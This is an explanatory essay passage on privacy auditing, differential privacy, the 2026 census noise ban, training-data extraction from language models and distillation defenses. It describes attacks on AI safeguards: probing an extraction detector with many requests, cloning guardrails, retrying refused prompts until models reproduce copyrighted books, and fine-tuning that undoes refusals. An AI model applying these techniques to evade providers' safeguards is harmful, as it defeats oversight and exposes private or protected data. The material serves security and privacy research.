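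These refusals helped reveal the detector's rule, whereas the refusal that gave away x3 revealed secret data. An auditor that checks true answers decides from the query, the history and the secret data. The user knows the auditor's rule but not the data, so a refusal narrows down what the data could be. A detector that looks for extractors decides from the request and what the provider knows about the account, and doesn't need to consult the secret. The sender doesn't know the detector's rule, and a refusal helps narrow it down.

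The company therefore obtained Claude's reasoning only from requests that succeeded. A rejection showed only that the detector had blocked that request, from that account, at that time, but the rejections helped the company see which techniques to leave out of the larger campaign.

A single refusal can reveal a salary completely, but one rejected request reveals very little about a boundary, which is why the company needed so many. Some of what the company learned will also become wrong if Anthropic retrains its detector, but the database's owner cannot make a user forget that x3 is 9.

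Making the detector predictable would not help, because an extractor with a copy of its rule could search for its mistakes without sending the provider any requests. A simulatable auditor, by contrast, can safely publish its rule, because someone who knows the rule still can't get an answer that it classifies as unsafe.

Outsiders can build approximate copies of guardrails, the filters that block harmful requests and answers. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained imitations of the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 on their visible decisions, spending less than $85 on API costs. The imitations matched the originals' rules at a rate above 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. These guardrails were not designed to catch extractors. A detector that also uses an account's history is probably harder to copy, because the same request can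 get different results from different accounts.

An extractor can also use refusals to choose which model to target. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable and gave up after the model's safeguards made the attempts less productive. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

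### What each remedy still tells the sender

A detector has an effect only if it changes what the extractor receives or can do. A provider therefore cannot completely hide its reaction from someone who can judge the results. The provider can still delay the reaction, make it harder to interpret, or make each test require more resources.

The simplest measure is to send the same error message for every blocked request. This hides which rule the request broke, but not that the provider blocked it. In the twelve-thousand-request test, the company needed to know only whether each technique worked, which it could tell from whether any reasoning came back, so uniform messages would have made little difference. They help more when the usual message would describe the rule, but then a customer blocked by mistake doesn't learn why either.

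A provider can also keep answering suspicious requests and ban the account later. The sender then learns that the provider noticed something, but not which request gave the account away, or whether the clue was in the payment details instead. But the sender keeps every answer received before the ban. Like offline auditing, delayed bans therefore protect a skill, which takes many answers to copy, better than a payroll, which a single answer can leak. If Anthropic had relied only on delayed bans during the test, the company might have received reasoning that Anthropic in fact withheld.

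Bans also matter less to a sender with spare accounts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first.

Silently giving worse answers removes the clear signal of a refusal. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected extractors receive, so that the sender has to compare many answers to notice a difference. But the agencies also report that Chinese AI companies already evaluate the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. This is easiest for tasks with checkable results, such as code that can be tested. Worse answers also harm honest customers who are mistaken for extractors more than refusals do, because a customer who doesn't notice the difference may rely on the answer instead of complaining or going elsewhere.

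If a provider charges for blocked requests, each block still reveals the same information, but the extractor has to pay for it. At one cent per blocked request, twelve thousand rejections would cost $120, and at a dollar each they would cost $12,000. Neither sum would deter a company training a large model, although the higher price might discourage someone working alone. Honest customers would also be charged when the detector blocked them by mistake. Some extractors would not pay at all, because they reach Claude through resellers known as proxy services. Anthropic says these services open accounts with stolen credit cards and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers.

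## Why did database research turn from refusing queries to adding noise?

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, a textbook on protecting personal data in statistics, give two reasons not to rely on query auditing. Refusing a query can itself reveal information, and checking what the answers reveal together can take too long. The check may even be impossible in some systems, for example if users can write their queries as programs. Two programs may work in completely different ways yet select groups of patients that differ by only one person, and no general method can always detect this.

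Simulatable auditors and limits on the kinds of queries allowed partly solve these problems. A theorem from 2003 was harder to get around because it applies to any system that accurately answers enough varied queries, regardless of how it determines which answers are safe.

### How rough answers reveal almost every record

In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) considered a database that holds one secret bit, a 0 or a 1, for each of *n* people. The bit could record whether a patient has an illness. A user can choose any group of patients and ask how many are ill. The system's answer may be wrong by at most *E*. They asked how large *E* must be to stop the user from working out almost every bit.

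In the first version of the theorem, the user has unlimited queries and computing time. Suppose there are 10,000 patients and every answer is within 25 of the truth. The user asks about every possible group, then searches for a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within 25. At least one exists, because the true list fits.

Any other list that fits must be nearly the same. For the group of patients who are actually healthy, the true count is 0, so the system's answer is at most 25, and a list that fits this answer can show at most 50 of them as ill. By the same reasoning, it can show at most 50 of the ill patients as healthy. The user doesn't need to know who belongs to either group, because the list fits the answers for all groups. It therefore has at most 100 errors and is correct for 99% of the patients. In general, the list has at most 4*E* errors, so a system can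 protect its data from this user only if the errors in its answers are a sizeable fraction of the size of the database.

No real user could ask about every group, since the number of groups among 10,000 patients has more than 3,000 digits. The second version of the theorem limits the user to polynomial time, so the work can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The user then needs on the order of *n* log² *n* queries, and the reconstruction works if the errors are always well below √*n*. For 10,000 patients, √*n* is 100, which is roughly the size of error at which protection becomes possible.

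The square root comes from the way random differences add up. Suppose every answer is within five of the truth, and consider a false list that shows 500 healthy patients as ill and 500 ill patients as healthy. The user picks a group by tossing a coin for each patient. The list's errors within the group rarely cancel exactly. The list's count typically differs from the true count by about 16, and about half the time it differs by more than ten. In those cases, the list's count must be more than five away from the system's answer, so the user can discard the list.

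Each new random group has about the same chance of ruling out the list, so the list is very unlikely to survive 20,000 of them. Even with up to 2^10,000 possible lists, the chance that any list with 1,000 or more errors survives is negligible. Whatever list remains is therefore right about more than 90% of the patients. Dinur and Nissim's efficient method avoids testing the lists one by one by letting each patient's value be any fraction between 0 and 1. This turns the search into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The method then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

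According to Dwork and Roth, later work showed that efficient reconstruction is possible even if 23.9% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, as long as the errors in the others are well below √*n*.

### What the theorem means for an auditor

An auditor that gives exact answers has an error of zero, so it can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by refusing queries. It is hard to know which ones to refuse. In the example, each query covers about 5,000 patients, and no single answer or pair of answers reveals anyone's status.

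With exact answers, about 2,000 random groups would be enough to rule out every list with 1,000 or more errors. The row method would almost certainly allow all 2,000 queries, because no combination of so few random rows isolates one patient. An exact auditor for yes-or-no data would have to refuse much earlier, but that kind of auditing can take impossibly long. An owner who wants to keep the bits secret must therefore give fewer or less accurate answers, even if every query looks safe.

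Genetic research ran into this kind of problem. To find genes linked to a disease, researchers compare how common DNA variants are among patients and in the general population. Researchers used to publish these frequencies for very large numbers of variants because they assumed that averages over many patients were anonymous. But someone who has a person's DNA can compare it with all the frequencies at once and may be able to tell whether that person was one of the patients. Dwork and Roth report that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by ending public access to such figures from the studies they fund.

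Errors smaller than √*n* can still be enough to protect the bits if the number of queries is well below the number of records, a case the theorem does not rule out. Errors of that size matter little to many researchers. For example, if the 10,000 patients are a random sample of a large population in which half the people are ill, chance alone typically moves the count by about 50. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an article on a website about differential privacy, the discovery of these reconstructions led directly to the definition of differential privacy.

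### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the probability of any output. Let *M* be a procedure that takes a database and produces a partly random output. It is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases *x* and *y* that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*x*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*y*) in *S*].

The number ε (epsilon) measures privacy loss. Adding or removing one person's record can make any result at most about 1.105 times as likely if ε is 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1. A looser version of the definition adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side.

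A study can meet this definition and still affect a person. If a medical database shows that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance may become more expensive. But the study would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record, so Dwork and Roth don't count this as a breach of the smoker's privacy.

Kenthapadi and colleagues' test for approximate values depended on an assumption about what the user already knew. Differential privacy needs no such assumption because it compares the outputs with and without a record, whatever the user may have learned from other sources.

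Such a guarantee requires randomness. Without it, a system always gives the same answer for the same data. If two databases produce different answers, changing one into the other a record at a time must change the answer at some step. A user who already knows that the real database is one of the two on either side of that step can tell from the answer which one it is, and so learns the record in which they differ.

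For a count, the usual method is the *Laplace mechanism*. The system calculates the true count and adds a random number *z*, drawn from a distribution with density

(ε/2) · e^(−ε|*z*|).

Small values of *z* are the most likely, and the average size of the error is 1/ε. One person can change a count by at most one, for example from 37 to 38, so a released figure such as 41.6 is at most e^ε times as likely with one of those counts as with the other. When ε is 0.1, the average error is 10, and about 5% of errors exceed 30.

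The size of the noise does not depend on the number of people in the group. An error of ten hardly matters in a count of 5,000 patients but makes a count of 12 useless. The noise therefore protects small groups without a minimum query size, and it also protects against the payroll manager who subtracts one large total from another.

A salary total needs more noise than a count, because one person can change the total by a whole salary but a count by only one. If nobody earns more than $200,000 and ε is 1, the average error in the total is $200,000. That is nearly half of the $432,000 total for the six designers, but it would change the average salary of 10,000 employees by only $20.

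### A budget for leakage

Noise would offer little protection if users could repeat a query without limit, because privacy losses add up even when each answer is safe by itself. With ε at 0.1, a user who asked for the same count 100 times and averaged the answers would typically get within about one of the true count.

Under *basic composition*, *k* answers with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most *k*ε, because the system draws new noise each time, so the probability ratios multiply and the exponents add. The 100 repeated answers have a total ε of 10, which would allow one person's record to make a result 22,000 times as likely.

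Basic composition assumes that every answer points toward the same conclusion about a person. In practice, some answers make it look likelier that the person's record is in the database and others make it look less likely, so they partly cancel out. *Advanced composition* takes account of this. If the owner accepts a small δ, the total loss is at most

ε · √(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

For small values of ε, the total now grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries.

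Suppose a hospital allows a total ε of 1 and, for advanced composition, a δ of one in a million. The table shows the average error in each count if the hospital divides the total equally among the queries.

| Number of counts | Average error, basic composition | Average error, advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 100 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 172 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 544 |

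Basic composition is better for ten counts, and advanced composition is better for the larger numbers. If the hospital has 10,000 patients, it can answer 100 queries with errors about as large as the chance variation in a random sample. To answer 10,000 queries, it needs errors well above √*n*, as we would expect from the reconstruction theorem. These figures assume the hospital adds separate noise to each answer. Dwork and Roth describe systems that coordinate the noise across answers, and in some cases these can answer vastly more queries with errors only slightly above √*n*.

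The hospital's total is a *leakage budget*, a limit on how much the answers together may reveal about any one record. The system subtracts each answer's privacy loss from the budget and stops answering when nothing is left. It needs to track only how many answers it has given and how much noise each contained. The limit is the same for a medical researcher as for someone trying to discover a neighbour's diagnosis, so nobody has to judge why a user is asking. It holds for any sequence of queries, even if the user chooses them after seeing earlier answers, and no later analysis of the answers can increase the loss.

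If the owner fixes the loss per query in advance, the system is also simulatable, because users can predict when it will stop answering. Users who share one budget can't exceed the limit by pooling their answers, but if ten users have separate budgets of 1, their combined loss can reach 10.

The budget limits only what answers reveal about individual records, so noise doesn't protect a skill that a model has learned from millions of them. But developers can train a language model under the same guarantee by treating each training text as a record.

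### What the guarantee costs

A leakage budget runs out, just as an auditor runs out of totals that are safe to release. The owner must then stop answering, or raise the limit and accept a weaker guarantee. Differential privacy doesn't eliminate refusals, but it lets the owner decide beforehand how to trade the number of answers against their accuracy.

That decision is difficult because the mathematics doesn't determine how large ε should be. Dwork and Roth consider a person whose records appear in 10,000 databases over a lifetime. For the total ε to stay within 1, except with extremely small probability, each database could use an ε of only about 1/800 over its entire existence. They call this too strict in practice, but a fresh allowance for every query would be too weak.

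They suggest a compromise, such as an allowance for each study or researcher, but acknowledge that somebody must then decide what counts as a study and who counts as a researcher. This is similar to the auditor's problem of knowing which queries belong together. They also propose a public register in which organisations would report how quickly they use up privacy and at what point they would retire the data.

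Noise distorts results most in small databases. If a clinic with 200 patients used the same budget as the hospital to answer 100 counts, each count would be off by an average of 54, more than a quarter of the clinic's patients. A larger sample would reduce the relative error, but one may never be available for a rare disease or a small town.

### The US census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect data from the 2020 census. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, describes how John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, led the switch to differential privacy. Bureau officials said they needed it because faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics.

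The bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress, but added it to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts. After early tests, many users of the data feared that the figures would be unusable. Alabama sued to block the system but later dropped the case. States across the country drew their districts from the noisy data.

The dispute resumed under the second Trump administration. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, banned "noise infusion" in new statistical products. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), the order took effect immediately, without public comment. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) quotes the order as calling any use of noise infusion "inconsistent with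 the Department's policies".

The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the bureau's leaders interpret the ban to cover swapping data between records, an older technique, as well as differential privacy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) lists two methods that remain. The bureau prefers coarsening, such as rounding figures or grouping ages into ranges. Suppression, which means withholding figures, is a last resort.

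The department argues that noise damaged trust in official statistics. A department spokesperson criticised the "indiscriminate" use of noise but did not respond when NPR asked for examples. The bureau says the order addresses concerns about accuracy but acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and groups.

Critics expect that loss to be severe. Abowd told NPR that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. Johnson and Bowen's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* compares the new rules to the 1980 census protections,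 which the bureau had already judged insufficient after simulating reconstructions of its own data.

The reconstruction theorem shows that the bureau cannot publish accurate figures on everything and also keep every respondent's answer secret, though it does not settle which statistics the public needs most. Adding noise lets the bureau publish many tables, but each contains errors, which matter most in small places. If the bureau coarsens or suppresses figures instead, it can publish more accurate figures but in fewer tables, and small places again lose the most. Suppression also fails if the bureau publishes a county's total and the figures for all but one of its towns, because anyone can find the missing figure by subtracting, as the payroll manager could.

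The bureau plans to release a demonstration of its new methods in mid-2027 and to use public comments in preparing the 2030 census. A new administration could revoke the order before then. The 2020 figures already published will keep their noise.

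## Can auditing protect a model's training data?

Of the three things an extractor can copy from a language model, the training data is the most like a payroll, because it consists of individual records, some of which should stay hidden while the service stays useful. A provider might therefore hope to protect it with the same kind of auditing.

Auditing a model differs from auditing a database in two important ways. A database auditor knows which records each query covers, but nobody has a complete list of what a model has memorised or of the requests that would make the model reproduce it. Most attacks on databases also had to combine several harmless answers, while a model can output a whole private passage in a single answer.

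### Measuring what a model has memorised

A model has memorised a passage if training on it made the model assign that passage an unusually high probability. The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). The results depend heavily on the model and the method. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

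A model can match a passage without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They gave it the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles that appeared after its training ended. The model produced the next ten tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the new ones, which it can't have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction. When the model had to produce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

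A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. If a passage has probability *p* of appearing in one answer to a given prompt, the probability that it appears at least once in *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Cooper and colleagues applied this to *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel was nearly certain to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The least likely of the memorised passages would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would last nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

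This formula is the closest thing a model provider has to the row method. For a known passage and a known prompt, it gives the chance that a given number of answers will reveal the passage. But a customer can send any prompt, and a passage that is almost impossible to obtain with one prompt may be easy with another.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 600,000 samples, picked out 1,800 that looked likely to contain memorised text, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that 604 did. Of these, 32 included contact details, half of them for private individuals. One sample contained a random string of 87 characters that came from a single document, where it appeared ten times. The team checked only a small fraction of its samples, so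 the total with memorised text was probably much higher.

There was no query stream to audit, because anyone could download GPT-2 and run it privately. If OpenAI had offered it only through an API, an auditor would have seen many requests, but none would have pointed to a particular person or document, because the researchers weren't looking for any particular record. An auditor can't write a row for such a query, because nobody knows in advance which records the answer will draw on.

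Three years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training text from ChatGPT for $200. The longest had over 4,000 characters. The team also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised. They estimated that they could recover perhaps a gigabyte of text with a larger budget.

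When the researchers used an older method on ChatGPT, only 0.02% of its output was in passages of 50 tokens or more that also appeared in a large collection of web text. Their new method raised the rate about 150 times. They then gave ChatGPT 1,000 of the longest passages they had recovered, each without its last 50 tokens. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related OpenAI model with less training as a chatbot completed 75%. A provider that ran the standard test on ChatGPT would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

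The volume of queries would probably not have raised an alarm. At OpenAI's price for the related model, $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, $200 buys about 100 million tokens of output, which is a lot of text for one person but a small bill for a business. The requests shared an unusual form, so OpenAI could have written a rule to catch them, but only after someone discovered that they worked. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw on August 30, 2023, waited 90 days before publishing, and thanked the company for helping to mitigate it. However, blocking one kind of request does not remove the text from the model.

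### Books from commercial models

In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues reported exact query counts for four commercial models. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team retried until an attempt succeeded. The table shows the best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with costs for the follow-up queries only.

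| Model | Attempts to get started | Follow-up queries | Cost | Share of book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 words |

These shares are conservative because the team counted only passages of at least 100 words. As a check, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue it.

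An alarm based on volume would have missed most of these extractions. Recovering nearly the whole book from Claude took 738 queries, while MiniMax's distillation campaign used more than 17,000 times as many. Extracting most of the book from Grok 3 took 53 queries, which a busy customer's program might send in a minute. The exception is the run on GPT-4.1, where an auditor that counted refusals could have noticed more than 5,000 failed attempts at the same request, although that run also extracted the least text.

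The content of the queries was more revealing than their number. An auditor that read them would have seen a customer repeatedly asking for the exact text of a published novel. A provider can stop that without calculating anything, and GPT-4.1 did refuse to continue after the first chapter. But the team recovered further text from it in a separate, more intensive set of runs.

The team notified the four companies on September 9, 2025. By November 29, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though companies regularly retire older models for other reasons. On December 9, when the 90-day waiting period ended, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

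### Queries that don't mention the book

In a later experiment, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) removed the clue in the content. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which means they trained the existing models further on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI and Google sell fine-tuning as a service. The training task was one that a company might use for a writing assistant, and the later queries described scenes without quoting the books. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some novels that were not among the fine-tuning examples.

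That figure is not comparable with the 95.8% for Claude, because Liu and colleagues counted any matching run of five words or more. When they fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, about three quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. But the models reproduced some books in long stretches. GPT-4o's runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of the whole of *Coraline*. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 books in the test.

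The researchers sampled 100 answers for each excerpt of 300 to 500 words. At that rate, an 80,000-word novel would take 16,000 to 27,000 answers, many more than Ahmed and colleagues needed. An auditor might notice 100 answers to the same request, but developers also sample repeatedly when they test a writing tool or want several drafts to choose from.

It would be even harder to tell from a query which text was at risk. Fine-tuning the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels led them to reproduce books by more than 30 other authors. Among GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the scene in the query. The auditor would therefore have to wait for the model's answer before deciding, whereas a payroll auditor can decide before the database calculates anything, because the query identifies the people whose salaries it adds up.

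The experiment also suggests that training a model to refuse mostly hides what it has memorised. The team used several books to test two versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta has released, one from before it was trained to follow instructions and one from after. The earlier version reproduced up to 92% of a book by the five-word measure. The later version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, which rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning.

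### Checking the answers

A provider can check answers as well as queries, and unlike an outsider, it knows which training data to compare them with. Nasr and colleagues show that searching a large collection of text this way is feasible. They combined nine terabytes of web text, built a 45-terabyte index of it, and compared all their models' outputs with it. The whole job took three weeks on one large machine. A company that serves millions of customers would need a much faster system, but it has many more machines.

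A provider that has a copy of a famous book, such as *Harry Potter*, could even keep a running total by marking off the pages each account has received, and stop after the first few. This is simpler than auditing a payroll because the provider only has to add up pages, not solve equations. But as with the payroll, a separate total for each account fails if several people collect different chapters, and a shared total would eventually stop honest readers from getting a short quotation.

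Google already checks Gemini's output for copied text. During the fine-tuning experiment, Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice that named the book and the passage's location. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that serves the model. The filter lowered some of Gemini's scores, but the model still reproduced large parts of other books. Such filters also miss close copies, and what they block can reveal what was in the training data.

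The provider also has to decide which matches to block. GPT-2 had memorised the full text of the MIT licence, a standard notice that programmers copy into their software. A filter that blocked every long match with the training data would block the licence, the Bible and *Frankenstein*. A filter that blocks only works on a list of protected texts can let these through, but no such list exists for the home addresses and private messages that end up on the web. Blocking shorter matches would catch more leaks, but the OLMo experiment showed that many short matches are only predictable text.

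### Removing duplicates

The provider can also try to stop the model from memorising the text. Repetition makes memorisation more likely. Carlini and colleagues found a web page that listed many links, some dozens of times, and tested which ones GPT-2 could reproduce. The largest version produced every link in the test that appeared at least 33 times, and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version, with less than a tenth as many parameters, produced none without extra help.

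Developers therefore remove duplicates from their training data, which also avoids wasting computing time on repeated text. The effect on extraction can be small. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia, a family of open models, trained on the original data and on data with duplicates removed. For the models with 6.9 billion parameters, the estimated number of different memorised passages was almost identical, at about 6.76 million. For those with 1.4 billion, removing duplicates lowered it by 5%, from 4.37 to 4.15 million. At both sizes, memorised text made up a slightly larger share of the output when duplicates had been removed.

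The researchers blame the coarse method, which left too much repeated text in place. GPT-2's developers had also removed duplicate documents, but that didn't fix the page that repeated the same link. A finer method can remove repeated paragraphs or sentences, but it still can't easily deal with a famous novel, which reviewers, students and fans quote in thousands of different documents. In the fine-tuning experiment, the books with the most ratings on the website Goodreads were also the ones the models reproduced most fully. Models can also memorize text that appears only once, so removing duplicates lowers the risk without setting a limit on it.

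### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. Ordinary training calculates how each text in a batch would change the model's parameters, then applies the average change. Private training caps each text's change and adds random noise to the total, so the finished model depends very little on any single text.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained this way from the start. The guarantee, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 800 words. If a random code appears in only one such sequence, an extractor's chance of obtaining it is at most about 7.4 times the chance of guessing it with a model that never trained on that sequence, plus about one in nine billion.

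This holds however many queries the extractor sends, because the privacy loss happens during training and the answers can't add to it. The provider doesn't need to record past queries, refuse any, or know which accounts belong together or what the model has memorised. Google tested about a million samples of training text with the standard method and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, though it did detect some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

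The guarantee protects individual sequences, which are not always what people want to protect. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. For text that appears in seven sequences, the factor of 7.4 is raised to the seventh power, or about 1.2 million, which is no real protection. Removing duplicates thus matters for private training too. A novel has the same problem even if it appears only once, because it spans a hundred or more sequences. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2020 that one person's details might appear on several web pages, which makes it unclear what should count as one record.

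The loss of accuracy is large. The table compares VaultGemma's percentage of correct answers with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
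| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have other causes, since Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training method. Private training also needs very large batches, because the same noise matters less when it is spread over more texts. VaultGemma processed about 518,000 sequences at each of 100,000 training steps.

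The biggest loss in the table is in general knowledge, and later work helps explain it. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on Wikipedia articles about newer AI products and then had it write about those products. An automatic checker judged 32.9% of claims correct for a model that had never seen the articles and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With differential privacy, 33.8% were correct at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε of 8, where the model had apparently learned nothing useful about the new products.

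These differences are only a few points, and the one at an ε of 16 was not statistically significant when the team averaged the results by topic. But human raters saw the same pattern. In the more accurate articles, the source text supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the private model with an ε of 16. The private models also made things up in place of what they had failed to learn.

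In further experiments, Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data. At stricter privacy settings, the model did not learn the fact even at the highest frequencies they tried. Better methods may reduce the number of repetitions needed, but they can't remove the conflict entirely. If a model can reliably state a fact that appears in only one training sequence, its answer reveals something about that sequence, which the guarantee forbids. This applies whether the fact is a patient's diagnosis or the population of a village.

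In September 2026, the team still chose VaultGemma as the privately trained model to test, and it is tiny by commercial standards. Providers could instead train a large model in the ordinary way and use differential privacy only when they fine-tune it on sensitive material. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) takes this approach with a model that completes programmers' code. The guarantee covers the private code, and the model keeps the general knowledge it acquired earlier. But as *VaultGemma* points out, the model also keeps anything it memorised during its original training, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

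## Why is a model's skill harder to protect than a database record?

Private training can hide one patient's record because a medical model works almost as well without that record. A provider can't hide a skill in the same way, because customers who pay for a model's ability to write code need answers that display that ability.

### When the useful answer is the secret

A payroll auditor can release a department's total, which helps a manager plan a budget, and withhold anything that would expose one person's salary. Every method for protecting databases, from minimum query sizes to noise, depends on this difference between what honest users need and what the owner has to hide.

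Distillation uses the same answers that users pay for. If a programmer asks a model to fix a function that sorts dates wrongly, the programmer pays for the corrected function, which is also what a student model would learn from. An auditor can't remove what the student would learn without also removing the correction.

Hiding details in each query and answer does not help much either. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which proposes such a protection, excludes distillation from its scope because masking one query at a time does not directly counter attempts to copy the whole function.

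An auditor that allowed no leakage of the skill would therefore have to refuse every request whose answer could teach a student something. It would have to withhold any correct answer to a question the student can't already handle, whoever asks. The auditor for yes-or-no data also had to refuse the first query about 500 patients. A hospital could avoid that refusal by adding noise to the count, but adding noise to a coding model's answers would make its code faulty.

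The provider can still allow some leakage and limit the quantity. This is more promising for a skill than for a salary, because copying a skill takes many answers. The limit has to be higher than honest customers need and lower than a copier needs, but copiers' needs vary. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes an extractor by the number of queries it can send, the number of different prompts it has and what the API lets it do. A defence that works against one combination of these may fail against another.

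Otherwise, the provider has to tell extractors apart from other customers. Calculating what the answers reveal doesn't settle this, because it is a judgment about the asker.

### Useful answers that teach less

This argument would be weaker if some answers were very useful to customers but of little use for training a student model. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, best support this objection. A classifier that labels a photo "cat" may also report a 10% probability for "dog" and 0.1% for "truck". Most customers need only the label, but a student model can learn from the probabilities that cats look more like dogs than like trucks.

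*Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) describes training a classifier so that all photos with the same label get nearly the same probabilities. It counts a classifier as undistillable if no student that learns from its probabilities is more accurate than a student trained by a standard method on correct labels, without the classifier. But an extractor with unlabelled photos can still get the labels from the classifier, so the method protects only what the probabilities would have added.

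Extractors may also depend less on the model's answers than it seems. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that researchers have greatly overestimated extraction attacks, because the reported successes relied mostly on data the extractor already had. If so, an extractor without suitable prompts would learn much less from the same number of answers.

How much a model's answers leak also depends on what kind of answers they are. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu and Wei, 2026) studied students that write their own text and receive the probability that the teacher would have written it. Text from the teacher reveals its preferences, but these probabilities can leave them hidden, since the student may never try what the teacher would have written. An API that only scored text might therefore leak less than one that writes it, but it could not replace a coding assistant.

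When a model writes long answers, the parts that are useful for training another model are often the parts that customers want. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher and an extractor may both ask for one, and leaving out steps makes it less useful to both.

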